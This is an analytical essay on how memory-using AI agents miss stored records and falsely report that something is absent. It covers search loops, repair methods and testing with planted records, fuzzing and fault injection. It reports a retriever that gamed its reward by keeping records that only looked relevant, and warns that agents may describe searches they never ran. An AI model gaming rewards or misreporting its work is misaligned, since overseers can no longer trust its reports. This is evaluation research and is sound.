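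If a list of the store's subjects had included baseball, that would have strongly suggested that the search had missed something. The agent could have read such a list before its first search. If all else failed, it could have asked the user which baseball team they follow.

### What a second search is worth

The earlier formula gives a 64% chance that a record exists after one empty search, if the chance was 90% beforehand (p = 0.9) and the search finds existing records 80% of the time (r = 0.8). Let s be the share of the first search's misses that a second search would find. If the second search also comes back empty, the chance that the record exists is

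p(1 − r)(1 − s) / [p(1 − r)(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

| Second search | Share of the first search's misses it finds (s) | Chance that it finds the record | Chance that the record exists if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same query, same method | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| Overlaps heavily with the first | 20% | 13% | **59%** |
| Independent of the first | 80% | 51% | **26%** |
| Nearly perfect on the first search's misses | 97% | 62% | 5% |

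A second search is therefore very informative if it is independent of the first, but adds almost nothing if it shares most of the first search's weaknesses. Real searches seem closer to the second case. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, adding keyword search and reranking to embedding search removed only 28% of the retrieval failures on raw text. With s = 0.28, an empty second search would leave a 56% chance that the record exists. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because the combined search still returned only five entries, whereas an agent can add new results to the old ones without dropping any.

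The second search should therefore use a different method, not just different wording. Keyword search and embedding search tend to miss different records, so each can find some that the other misses. Filtering by website or date doesn't depend on keywords or embeddings, so it can find a record that both searches missed.

A second search is worth much less when the agent had little reason to expect a record in the first place.

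### Searching until the evidence is enough

Some systems search several times and have a model judge along the way whether the evidence is sufficient. The idea goes back to Self-RAG (2023) and corrective retrieval-augmented generation (2024). Self-RAG trained a language model to decide when to retrieve and to critique the passages it received. Corrective retrieval-augmented generation used a small model to grade the retrieved documents and searched the web when the grades were poor.

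Jiang, Li and Li (2026), in *MemRetriever*, applied this idea to an agent's memory in September 2026. They trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, that searches the store and leaves the answering to another model. It works in rounds:

1. The model reads the question and the evidence so far, and writes down what is still missing.
2. It chooses one of three actions. It can send several queries at once, which suits a vague question, or a single query aimed at a known gap. It can also review the evidence, which means scoring the records, discarding irrelevant ones and judging whether the rest are enough to answer from.
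3. It stops when a review finds the evidence sufficient, or after six rounds. It then passes on at most five records.

For the question "What did Melanie realize after the charity race?", the model began with three differently worded queries because the memory might describe the event in other words. When asked where a railroad's owner has its headquarters, it first searched for the owner and then searched again using the owner's name. That question would be hard to answer with a single search, as was the banana-bread example from MemFail.

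The table compares the loop with a single embedding search that returns five records. LongMemEval, like LoCoMo, tests memory of long conversations. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers.

| Search | Recall, LoCoMo | Correct answers, LoCoMo | Recall, LongMemEval | Correct answers, LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 73.0% | 80.5% | 91.5% | 77.2% |
| Loop, MemRetriever trained on examples only | 78.8% | 78.5% | 89.3% | 76.6% |
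| Loop, MemRetriever after reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 83.0% | 90.5% | 81.9% |
| Loop, DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 82.5% | 84.7% | 91.0% | 83.4% |

On LoCoMo, the fully trained model recovered a net 28% of the needed records that the single search had missed, about the same share as in the comparison by Yuan and colleagues. On LongMemEval, recall fell slightly but the answers improved, so the gain must have come from something other than finding more records, perhaps from discarding irrelevant ones. The partly trained model found more of the needed records on LoCoMo than the single search did but still led to worse answers, so better recall does not guarantee better answers.

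It is hard to judge from these results how much computation the loop takes. The answering model received less text on LoCoMo (673 tokens instead of 761) and more on LongMemEval (662 instead of 472). These counts seem to leave out the search itself, and several rounds of written reasoning would take far more than 700 tokens.

#### Records that only look relevant

Jiang and colleagues first rewarded their model for keeping records that resembled the correct evidence. The model learned to keep records that looked relevant but lacked the needed facts, so its reward rose while its answers got no better. They then rewarded it only for records that covered those facts. Under this reward, the review step sometimes discarded evidence that the answer needed. They fixed this by adding a penalty for each needed fact the model dropped, six times as large as the reward for removing a redundant record.

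An agent that lowers its similarity threshold after an empty search may retrieve the missing record along with many that merely share its subject. A model then has to tell them apart, and it can err by accepting a near-match, which attributes to the user a preference they never expressed, or by rejecting the right record after the search has found it.

#### Learning from earlier searches

*R²-Mem* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) improves a similar loop without training the search model. The loop splits a question into the facts needed to answer it and chooses a keyword search, an embedding search or a page lookup. It merges the results into a running summary, then checks whether the summary answers the original question. If not, it writes a follow-up query and starts another round.

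They add a bank of lessons from past searches. GPT-4o grades each step of a sample of earlier searches, and the search model turns the clearly good and clearly bad steps into short pieces of advice. In a new search, the system looks up advice from similar situations and adds it to the prompt. The table compares the system with GAM, a loop of the same kind without lessons, using May 2026 results on LoCoMo. F1 measures the overlap between an answer's words and those of the correct answer.

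| Search model | F1 without lessons | F1 with lessons | Rounds without lessons | Rounds with lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.0 | 39.2 | 2.47 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.8 | 51.4 | 1.84 | 1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0 | 55.4 | 1.55 | 1.47 |

The lessons improved the smallest model's score by 22.6% but the largest model's by only 4.5%, so a current model might gain little. Both systems search repeatedly, so these figures measure the benefit of the lessons rather than of searching again. In a test with the 7B model, lessons from bad steps alone helped slightly more than lessons from good steps alone.

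Lessons can also mislead, because a past lesson may resemble the current question and still be wrong for it (Li, 2026, *CAVE-Mem*). For example, advice about counting helps when the records list separate events but hurts when the question is about how long something lasted. Li's system applies a lesson only if it suits the type of memory and the kind of answer required, stays within the evidence, and has helped in comparable cases. Otherwise the system keeps the original answer.

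### Agents that search stored files

A coding agent, which can run commands and open files, can search a memory store much as a programmer searches a project, by looking for exact words, opening a promising file, reading around the match and trying again. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with 451 questions about past sessions on customized websites, including a shop, a forum and a business platform. The questions are about how the websites work, such as which steps complete a task, rather than what a user likes. The larger version has roughly 500 sessions for each question, or about 115 million tokens, and usually only one or two sessions contain the answer.

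The researchers designed AgentRunbook-R and AgentRunbook-C themselves. In AgentRunbook-R, a model writes several queries for separate stores of page states, events and notes. AgentRunbook-C is a coding agent with written instructions, summaries of the stored sessions and a script for inspecting them.

| Method | Correct, smaller version | Correct, larger version | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
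| Embedding search of page states and notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26 to 27 |
| Codex, an unmodified coding agent | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177 to 186 |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108 to 140 |

Wu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by cause. Both coding agents made fewer retrieval errors than the methods based on embedding search, and they also led to fewer errors in which the answering model had the right session but misread it.

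Part of this advantage may come from the models. The coding agents used GPT-5.4-mini at very high reasoning effort, whereas the other methods used the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B to write queries, or no model at all, so the test does not isolate the effect of searching files. It still shows that a slow, active search can find much that a quick one misses, though it takes several hundred times as long.

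### What a store must expose

An agent could judge an empty result better if it knew what the store contained. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, examined what a store has to expose for this. Their summary has two parts and reveals none of the stored values:

- counts of the records that are active, replaced, withdrawn or expired
- a list of attribute names by category, such as "hiking_preference" or "current_reading_list"

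An agent that needs the user's preferred hikes can see from such a list that the store has something on the subject. If its search then finds nothing, the search probably missed it. Most of the study, from October 2026, is about whether an agent can tell that the store holds an outdated record it should not use. But Mullick and Tüzün also tested whether models could judge if the store covered a question at all. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a covered question higher than an uncovered one, so guessing scores 0.5.

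The names made a large difference to the scores. With summaries that included them, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.88 on questions about the memory system Mem0 and 0.90 on questions about another, A-MEM. Its scores fell by 0.10 and 0.11 when the summaries contained only what those systems can express. The score of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell by 0.29 on a pooled set of 66 questions. Summaries built from what the two systems had actually written were hardly better than no summary.

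Reading the list may not need a model call, since a program that compared the question's embedding with each name did about as well on coverage as GPT-4.1 mini.

Persona2Web's records have no attribute names, so a developer would have to add subject labels, probably by having a model assign them as the system stores each record. A label such as "baseball" would then be good evidence that relevant records exist, but its absence would be weaker evidence that they don't, because labeling can go wrong. For example, FR-Bank, a system that Mullick and Tüzün examined, had marked 5,968 of its 18,936 entries as outdated when only about 102 were.

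An overview can also save time. Removing the summaries of stored sessions increased AgentRunbook-C's time per query from 108 to 155 seconds on the smaller version of LongMemEval-V2, and from 140 to 212 seconds on the larger one. Its accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points.

The evidence for coverage lists is still thin. Mullick and Tüzün used only records from 40 invented users and did not test whether an agent that judges coverage better also gives better answers.

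### When to stop searching and ask

A search loop that stops only when it has enough evidence may never stop if the record does not exist. The published algorithm for R²-Mem has no limit on the number of rounds. Its searches averaged fewer than two rounds, but on benchmarks where the answer is usually in the history. While preparing training data for MemRetriever, Jiang and colleagues found that longer searches drifted from the original question and that a model that had missed its target kept sending nearly the same query, so they capped the number of rounds.

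The agent also needs to record why the search ended. Six rounds without sufficient evidence count as an empty match, the second of the four search results described earlier. If the next model receives the leftover records without a note that the search didn't find sufficient evidence, it may treat them as the answer.

How long a search takes also affects whether the agent should search again or ask the user. A reworded embedding or keyword search takes a fraction of a second, plus the time for a model to write the query, so an agent can try two or three different methods before asking. A search through stored files can take two minutes or more, so a short question will often be quicker if the user is present. If the agent is working overnight, the long search is the better choice.

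StateWise, the system that Peng and colleagues built for coding agents, checks facts about the computer or the project by looking, without changing anything. It asks the developer only about matters it cannot settle this way, such as intentions and preferences, and it names the disputed fact in its question. A web agent following the same rule could check for itself whether the user bought a monitor in March, but would need to ask the user to confirm that they have no favorite baseball team.

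### Repairing a mistake afterwards

Some false reports of absence will get past every check, and the agent may save them. Deleting a saved report does not undo what the agent has already based on it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that starts from a faulty record and traces its later effects. The method needs a log that links each memory to the conclusions, actions and further memories based on it.

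1. Starting from the faulty record, the program marks everything that depends on it. A step that merely happened later does not count.
2. It keeps any marked item that has at least one independent source. This test is lenient, because a plan that fixes a destination and a budget passes even if the source supports only the destination.
3. It deletes the faulty record and sets aside memories that repeat its false details.
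4. It reruns the affected steps that the final answer depends on, and writes a new answer.

In August 2026, they tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 failed tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. They then reran the last request with the repaired store to see whether the failure returned. The fourth column of the table combines the two results.

| Repair method | Answer corrected | Failed again, of those corrected | Corrected and stayed correct | Model calls |
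|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 62.6% | 5.7 |
| A model reviews the run and decides what to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 67.9% | 9.8 |
| Rollback, but rerunning nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78.0% | 24.0 |

Rollback corrected the most answers, but the model review produced more repairs that lasted. Rerunning nearly everything worked best overall, but took four times as many model calls as selective rollback. For a preference that will matter for months, the extra calls are probably worth making. Most of the failures that returned under selective rollback involved outdated records, where 78.1% of the corrected cases failed again.

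Rollback can start only after someone identifies a faulty record that the agent wrote, such as "User has no preferred MLB team". A retrieval miss alone leaves no such record. Rollback also cannot reverse anything outside the agent's own memory, such as a mistaken paperback purchase.

StateWise tries to repair a false record before the next action. When the agent proposes an action, the system removes or changes one retrieved record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, that record was decisive, and StateWise checks whether it is still valid. It writes any correction to the store, keeps the old version for reference, and has the agent plan again. The new action must then pass a separate check. If a decisive record remains in doubt, the agent stops.

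In Peng and colleagues' tests of October 2026, which used simulated developer replies, StateWise raised the share of correct and safe outcomes from 38.7% to 93.3% when the agent's memory held a false record. Without the step that saves the correction, the rate fell by 76.7 percentage points. The corrections also lasted in sequences where only the memory carried over. The agent got 92.7% of the later tasks right, about as many as when its memory had been correct from the start. In a separate comparison, an agent that was only prompted to refresh its information did so in 105 of 150 tasks and got 42.0% of the tasks right, compared with 88.7% for StateWise.

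StateWise can only test records that the search has returned, so it would not detect a retrieval miss by itself. It could detect a saved note that the user has no baseball team. Removing that note might change the plan, and only the user can confirm whether the note is true, so the system would ask them.

### Which controls reach which errors

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) examines 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. A language model, Claude, read each run in full and recorded where the error began, whether anything contradicted it, and which controls would have caught it.

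| Control | Failed runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents left unused | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits, agreed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for ending runs that have stalled | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

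These are judgments about what might have helped. Nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. The tasks also did not involve a user's history, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to priorities for a personal web agent.

The judge ranks first because contradicting evidence appeared before the failure in 68 of the 95 runs. In 41 of those runs the agents received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. The agents or their tools flagged something wrong in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief.

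Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the error came from the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it. A web agent that restarts with the same query and the same search would probably repeat its error too.

Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a checker added little when it had the same information as the agent it was checking. This is a serious limit for memory searches, because a missed record is in the store but not in the run, and a judge that reads only the run cannot find it. MemRetriever's review step has this weakness, since it judges only the records its own searches returned. A judge with a different search tool has a better chance of finding the record, for the same reason that a second search should use a different method.

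Even without a search tool, a judge could have rejected the false report in the sports-team run, because the user's own request contradicted it.

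## Testing whether an agent can be relied on

A developer who adds these checks still needs to know how often false reports of absence get past them. A tester can measure this by planting records in a memory store and then asking the agent for what they contain. Ordinary use can't reveal the rate, because nobody knows which records the agent should have found.

### Planting a record

Suppose a tester adds three searches for Milwaukee Brewers tickets to a store of 2,000 ordinary records and checks that no other record suggests a team the user follows. The tester then runs the agent in four ways.

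| Run | Store | What the user asks | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Records planted | "Which baseball team do I follow?" | A write failure, a retrieval miss or a misread record |
| Indirect request | Records planted | "Find two tickets for my team's next home game" | If the direct question succeeded, the agent did not search, searched badly or did not apply what it found |
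| Record removed | Planted records deleted | The same indirect request | The agent names a team without evidence |
| Oracle condition | Planted records handed to the agent | The same indirect request | The agent cannot apply the record or cannot operate the website |

The Brewers suit this test better than the New York Yankees, because an agent that guesses is more likely to name a famous team. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the store. Otherwise an agent that saves "User has no preferred MLB team" in one run could affect the results of the next.

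Li, Du and colleagues carried out most of this test in *Keep It InMind* (July 2026). They inserted each of 125 personal facts into the middle of a long conversation history, let 38 more sessions pass, and then asked for the fact directly. They also made an indirect request whose correct answer depended on the fact. In one case, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour. They checked both whether the fact had reached the answering model and whether the response took it into account. GPT-5-mini wrote and judged all the answers. The table shows results for some of the systems, using the larger of two embedding models.

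| System | Direct question answered | Fact reached the model on the indirect request | Response took account of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100.0% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| MemoryOS | 96.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| Mem0 | 76.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Plain embedding search | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| **Fact placed in the prompt (oracle condition)** | | **100.0%** | **84.0%** |

A-Mem's search rarely returns a stored fact when the user's request depends on it but doesn't ask for it directly. GPT-5-mini could usually apply the fact when given it in the oracle condition. A test with only direct questions would miss this retrieval failure and suggest that A-Mem recalls every fact.

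MemoryOS's responses took account of the fact about twice as often as the fact reached the model, so some of them must have been right for another reason, such as a general warning that macarons contain nuts. A run with the record removed would show how often this happens, but InMind's only controls are the direct question and the oracle condition.

These cases are also unusually hard. Li and colleagues discarded 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the stored fact obviously resembled the request. A request that mentions "my team" gives a search more information to match. When they always kept a simple user profile in the agent's context instead of searching for it, the success rate rose to 68.8%.

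*Memory Tax* (2026) compares two forms of the oracle condition, in which a tester gives the agent either the original text or the entry that the memory system made from it. If the agent succeeds with the original but fails with the entry, the system lost something when it wrote the entry. For two of the systems in these October 2026 tests, MAGMA and LightMem, both forms gave similar results, well above what the systems achieved with their own searches. Their stores contained the evidence, but their searches had trouble finding it.

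### What to measure

An invented example shows how the measures relate. A tester makes 100 indirect requests, each with one planted record, and the search returns that record 80 times. In those 80 runs, the agent applies the record 60 times, misapplies it 15 times and reports 5 times that the user has no such preference. In the other 20 runs, it reports that there is no preference 12 times and guesses wrongly 8 times. Of the 60 runs in which the agent applied the record, 15 fail because of website problems. The tester then repeats the 100 requests with the records removed, and the agent invents a preference 30 times.

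| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the planted records that the search returns | 80% |
| False absence rate | Share of runs with a planted record in which the agent reports that no such record or preference exists | 17% |
| Rate of invented preferences | Share of runs with the record removed in which the agent attributes a specific preference to the user | 30% |
| Correct use | Share of runs with a retrieved record in which the agent applies it correctly | 75% |
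| Task success | Share of runs with a planted record in which the agent completes the task as the user would want | 45% |

A perfect search could prevent at most 12 of the 17 false reports of absence here, because the other five occurred even though the agent had the record. The false absence rate therefore reflects other errors as well as records that the search misses.

The tester also has to decide which statements count as false reports of absence. If the agent fails to retrieve a user's preferred baseball team and states "You have no preferred team", that counts, whether the statement appears in the answer or only in the agent's reasoning. "This search found no baseball team" is true after the same failure, so it belongs in a separate count of accurately reported misses.

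An agent could avoid false reports of absence by always guessing, or avoid inventing preferences by always reporting absence, so a test needs to measure both errors. *EdgeMem* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a memory system tested in September 2026 with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. The system correctly rejected 92.6% of 446 questions that the conversation could not answer, but it also declined to answer 28.0% of 1,540 answerable questions. That is about 33 unsupported answers and 431 unnecessary refusals, so the 92.6% alone would be misleading.

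*MemArena* (2026) pairs each question based on a made-up event with a similar question about a real one. An agent that refuses every question would score 50% if the two scores were averaged, but reporting them separately shows that it scores zero on the real events.

### Why the final result is not enough

Agents can have the same success rate for different reasons. On Persona2Web, two agents each succeeded on 2% of requests. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with Browser-Use and pre-execution access scored 0.680 for personalization but only 0.197 for completing the task, while Gemini-2.5-Flash with AgentOccam and on-demand access scored 0.486 and 0.403.

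A good result can also hide a false report of absence, as in the run about work-related books. A judge that saw only the final search in that run would have no reason to object.

Kim and colleagues measured how much more often a judge agrees with humans when it sees more of the run. They had agents based on GPT-4.1 attempt 50 new requests twice, once with on-demand access and once with pre-execution access. Human annotators compared the two runs on three criteria, choosing the better run or calling a tie on each. The table shows how often GPT-5-mini, acting as the judge, agreed with the annotators when given different parts of the runs.

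| What the judge saw | Website | Preferences | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps, with the agent's reasoning | 84% | 88% | 74% |
| All actions, without the reasoning | 84% | 56% | 68% |
| Final action and its reasoning | 83% | 46% | 70% |

The extra information made almost no difference to judging the website, which is easy to see from the outcome. Preferences are harder to judge from a final page. If an agent ends up on the page for a $25 course, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the user's budget or picked the course by chance.

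The size of the gap partly reflects what the judges scored. GPT-5-mini scored retrieving a preference and applying it separately when it had the full reasoning, but with less information it could score only whether the agent had applied the preference. The test covers only 50 requests, though a gap of 42 percentage points is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

A tester who reads an agent's reasoning should also record every query and result, because the agent may describe a thorough search that it never made.

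### Crediting a "no" only after a proper search

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) uses such a record to score agents without a model judge. In one part of the benchmark, called Silence, the agent has to say whether something happened, such as whether anyone wrote a report after an incident. A correct "no" earns only 30% of the score. The other 70% depends on whether the agent looked in the places where the evidence would be.

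The test simulates a company with 22,530 events over 60 days, spread across nine systems such as email, chat and a document store. A program searches the event log for events that should have led to another event, such as an incident that should have led to a report. If the second event is missing, the program lists the places an agent must check before reporting its absence. Some of the agent's 39 questions concern events that did happen, so an agent that always answers "no" will get those wrong.

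In June 2026, Flynt tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on these questions. One question was whether a page involving an employee called Jamie had been created in the document store on a certain date. The page existed and was among the eleven items the agent was supposed to check, but the agent never opened it. It reported that Jamie had created no page that day and that a colleague had created the relevant one. It scored 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the search, for an overall score of 0.191.

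Flynt then gave two other models the question and the agent's response and asked them to rate the response. Kimi-K2.6 gave it 0.90 and credited the agent with checking all the activity on that date. ChatGPT-5.5 gave it 0.85. Neither model had the correct answer or the search log, so neither could have detected that the agent had skipped the page. A judge with both would have had a much easier task, but when the log is available, a program can check it directly.

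Across all 39 questions, the agent's average answer score was 0.359 when it could search and 0.487 when it had no access to the company's data. Incomplete searches may have made it wrongly confident that things had not happened, but the difference is about five questions, so chance could also explain it. The average search score was 0.421.

To use this method on a personal history, a tester must list the places that could contain evidence of a preference. For a baseball team, the list might include ticket purchases, searches for scores and visits to team websites. GroundEval drafts such a list by monitoring an agent's run, and a person then corrects it. Flynt warns that the draft will omit any source the agent did not use in that run. Those sources matter most in a test for missed records, so the tester should write the list from the planted records instead.

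### Injecting faults and rewording requests

An agent that does well with a clean request and a working search may still fail when either changes. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested both kinds of change with 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping. A program checked the final state of each task, such as whether the right passenger held a confirmed reservation. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

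Gupta reworded the requests at two levels. The lighter rewording replaced words with synonyms, changed date formats and reordered the requirements. The heavier rewording also paraphrased the request, added irrelevant details and inserted corrections. The agents using Gemini succeeded in 96.9% of 160 runs with the original wording and 88.1% of 160 runs with the heavier rewording. With the heavier rewording, those using GPT-4o succeeded in 88.8% of runs. Since the 160 runs repeat the same 20 tasks, they are weaker evidence than 160 separate tasks would be.

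In the fault tests, a program intercepted the agent's tool calls and sometimes returned an error or altered data. Agents succeeded in 98.8% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.8% with rate limits, which reject requests sent too often. Each figure covers 80 runs, so the gap between timeouts and rate limits is only four runs. After a rate-limit error, agents tended to abandon the task even though they could have tried again.

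Gupta's list of possible faults includes an empty response, but the mix of faults in these experiments leaves it out. That omission matters here because an empty response is the fault most likely to produce a false absence report. A tester of a memory store could inject these faults:

| Injected fault | What a reliable agent does |
|---|---|
| The search times out | Tries again, then reports that it could not search |
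| The search returns nothing although the record exists | Tries another method, then reports only what its searches found |
| The search returns similar records but not the planted one | The same, without treating a near-match as the user's preference |
| The record arrives without the decisive detail | Looks for the full record or asks the user |

The third fault most closely imitates a retrieval miss. It also lets the tester measure how often a miss leads to a false report of absence, without waiting for the search to fail on its own.

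#### Searching for failures automatically

A tester can write only so many variations by hand. Fuzzing, a long-established way to test software, generates large numbers of altered inputs and looks for ones that cause a failure. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, apply it to agent memory with a program called U-Fuzz. It starts from a stored history and a question with a known answer, then makes one of six kinds of change:

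- It rewords the question without changing its meaning.
- It asks about something else that the store contains.
- It asks about something that the store does not contain.
- It updates the stored fact.
- It deletes the stored fact.
- It changes an unrelated fact, which should not affect the answer.

For example, U-Fuzz changes "What are Melanie's pets' names?" to "What are the names of Melanie's pets?" If the system answers the first version correctly but not the second, U-Fuzz has found a failure.

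U-Fuzz keeps altered questions that reach new records or produce a new ranking of results, and alters them again. It does not use failures to guide this search. In September 2026, Meng and colleagues compared it with simpler methods on four memory systems, using conversations from LoCoMo. The table shows the average number of different failures each method found in 8,000 runs.

| Method | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
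|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 12.7 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Changes chosen to reach new records | 27.7 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
| **U-Fuzz** | **45.3** | **73.3** | **62.0** | **53.7** |

On Mem0, the method in the second row reached 59% of the stored records and U-Fuzz reached 62%, yet U-Fuzz found far more failures. Retrieving a record once is therefore weak evidence that the system will find it again when the wording changes. Changing the question exposed more failures than changing the store in three of the systems, but the reverse was true of Graphiti, which keeps its memories in a linked graph.

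In tests with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, U-Fuzz also found more failures than random changes did when it had access to only the final answers. Without the search results, it could not distinguish a retrieval miss from a use failure.

These counts are not failure rates, because U-Fuzz deliberately searches for failures and counts repeated ones once. Its 45 failures in 8,000 runs do not mean that Mem0 fails 0.6% of the time. A tester can use fuzzing to find which kinds of request cause problems, then use a fixed set of planted records to measure how often those problems occur.

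Meng and colleagues confirm that a fact is absent by checking the store's own records or operation logs, never by inferring it from a failed search. Every planted-record test needs this precaution, because asking the agent whether it still remembers a deleted fact would rely on the same behavior the test is meant to measure.

### Repeated runs and sample size

An agent that succeeds once may fail the next time on the same task. The measure pass^k is the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. If a tester runs each task n times and a given task succeeds c times, the estimate is the average over all tasks of

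C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For a task that succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, the estimate for three successes in a row is C(9, 3) / C(10, 3) = 84/120, or 70%.

If every run has a 90% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. So an agent that looks dependable in a single test may fail most users at least once in eight uses.

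In April 2026, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues measured this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, using OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. The next table compares the results of three runs with what we would expect if every task were equally difficult and the runs were independent.

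| Model | Success per run | All three runs succeed | Expected with equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

The agents did much better than the simple calculation predicts because they solved some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. The 43% in the earlier example is therefore the lowest pass^8 possible with a 90% average. The highest is 90%, which an agent would get if it always succeeded on nine tasks in ten and never on the rest. If finding a user's baseball team were one of the tasks it never solved, that agent would still fail the user every time.

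Setting the models to choose their most likely output at every step did not make the agents reliable. It raised the rate of three successes in a row for two smaller models, from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, but lowered it for a third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. Cosmetic changes to the desktop also lowered Claude's rate, from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Clearer instructions helped more consistently, raising the rate to 57.6% for GPT-5, 67.3% for Claude and 38.2% for Kimi. With up to five retries and feedback from a simulated user, the rates reached 63.2%, 70.6% and 63.4%. The simulated user knew how the benchmark would score the task, so a real user might not help as much. Still, requests that leave out preferences are deliberately ambiguous, so a test that never lets the agent ask a question may underestimate the agent.

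#### What zero failures means

Suppose an agent makes no false absence reports in 60 trials. Its true rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3 / n

If an agent has no failures in 60 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. A single failure in 60 trials raises the limit to about 8%.

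A 5% rate of false reports is high for an agent people use often. If the errors were independent, an agent that needs 20 stored preferences in a month would make at least one false report in 64% of months.

Only trials with a planted record count toward this total, because a false absence report is impossible without one. The trials should also cover different users, preferences and wordings, since running the same query on the same store sixty times gives the tester little more information than running it once.

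### Using a model to locate mistakes

Reading hundreds of long runs takes people a lot of time, so developers often have a language model do it. Rahman and colleagues tested how well six models could find the first mistake in failed runs that people had already labeled. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in software engineering, finding the first mistake in 26.8% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did best in terminal tasks, at 32.3%. In biology tasks, where runs averaged about 10 steps instead of roughly 30, GPT-5.5 found it 63.2% of the time.

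The models often came close to locating the first mistake. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of it in 48.7% of the software runs, which could save a person much of the reading. The models were better at detecting whether a run contained a mistake at all than at locating it, but their detection rates differed widely. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 flagged 82.0% of the faulty runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 31.7% of the faulty runs. Switching from one model to the other could therefore greatly change an agent's apparent error rate even if the agent stayed the same.

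Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model called Scout, with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labeled runs from software and terminal tasks. Scout first learned from written explanations of which steps were wrong, then practiced on its own analyses and received a reward for correct ones. For faulty runs, most of the reward came from multiplying two scores, the share of correct steps Scout left alone and the share of wrong steps it caught. Scout therefore earned nothing from this part of the reward if it approved every step, whereas averaging the scores would have given it half marks.

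Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models, including in biology tasks, which were not part of its training. It can also choose among several attempts by an agent at the same task:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Attempt chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (terminal tasks) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench (software engineering) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biology) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

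Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same attempts, reached 84.3% on Terminal-Bench and 75.8% on SWE-bench.

Choosing the best of several attempts works when each attempt runs in its own copy of the environment. A web agent can't buy five sets of tickets and keep the best one, but it could try the lookup several times before it acts. None of the runs came from web agents, and the labels don't count a failed search as a mistake, so it is unknown whether Scout can spot a retrieval miss.

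The planted-record test is easier to grade because the tester knows which record the agent needed. A program can check whether the search returned that record, so a model only has to judge whether the agent reported an absence and whether it applied the preference. A person should still check a sample of the model's verdicts, including some from runs it passed.

### Synthetic users, old models and changing websites

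A test can be accurate in its own setting and still poorly predict how well an agent will serve a real person. Persona2Web's users, for example, are synthetic, whereas real histories contain gifts, purchases by other members of the household and tastes that change without notice. These could make preferences harder to infer, but real people may also leave more evidence of a strong habit than a generated history does, so it is uncertain whether the test overestimates or underestimates how well an agent would do with real users.

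Testers can reduce this problem by planting a preference in copies of real users' histories, with the users' consent. The preference is still artificial, but the agent has to find it among real records. Testers also have to check that nothing in the user's own history conflicts with it.

Kim and colleagues started with 144 sites from earlier benchmarks and kept 105 after removing those with outdated content, regional restrictions or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that block automated visitors. Their results therefore apply to websites that were relatively easy for an agent to use.

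Scores from old models are weak evidence of a current model's success rate. Differences between test conditions may last longer, but they can also change. For instance, a note that other records might match held back only the newest agents. A developer should rerun the test with the model people will use, and again whenever the model, the search or the format of the records changes.

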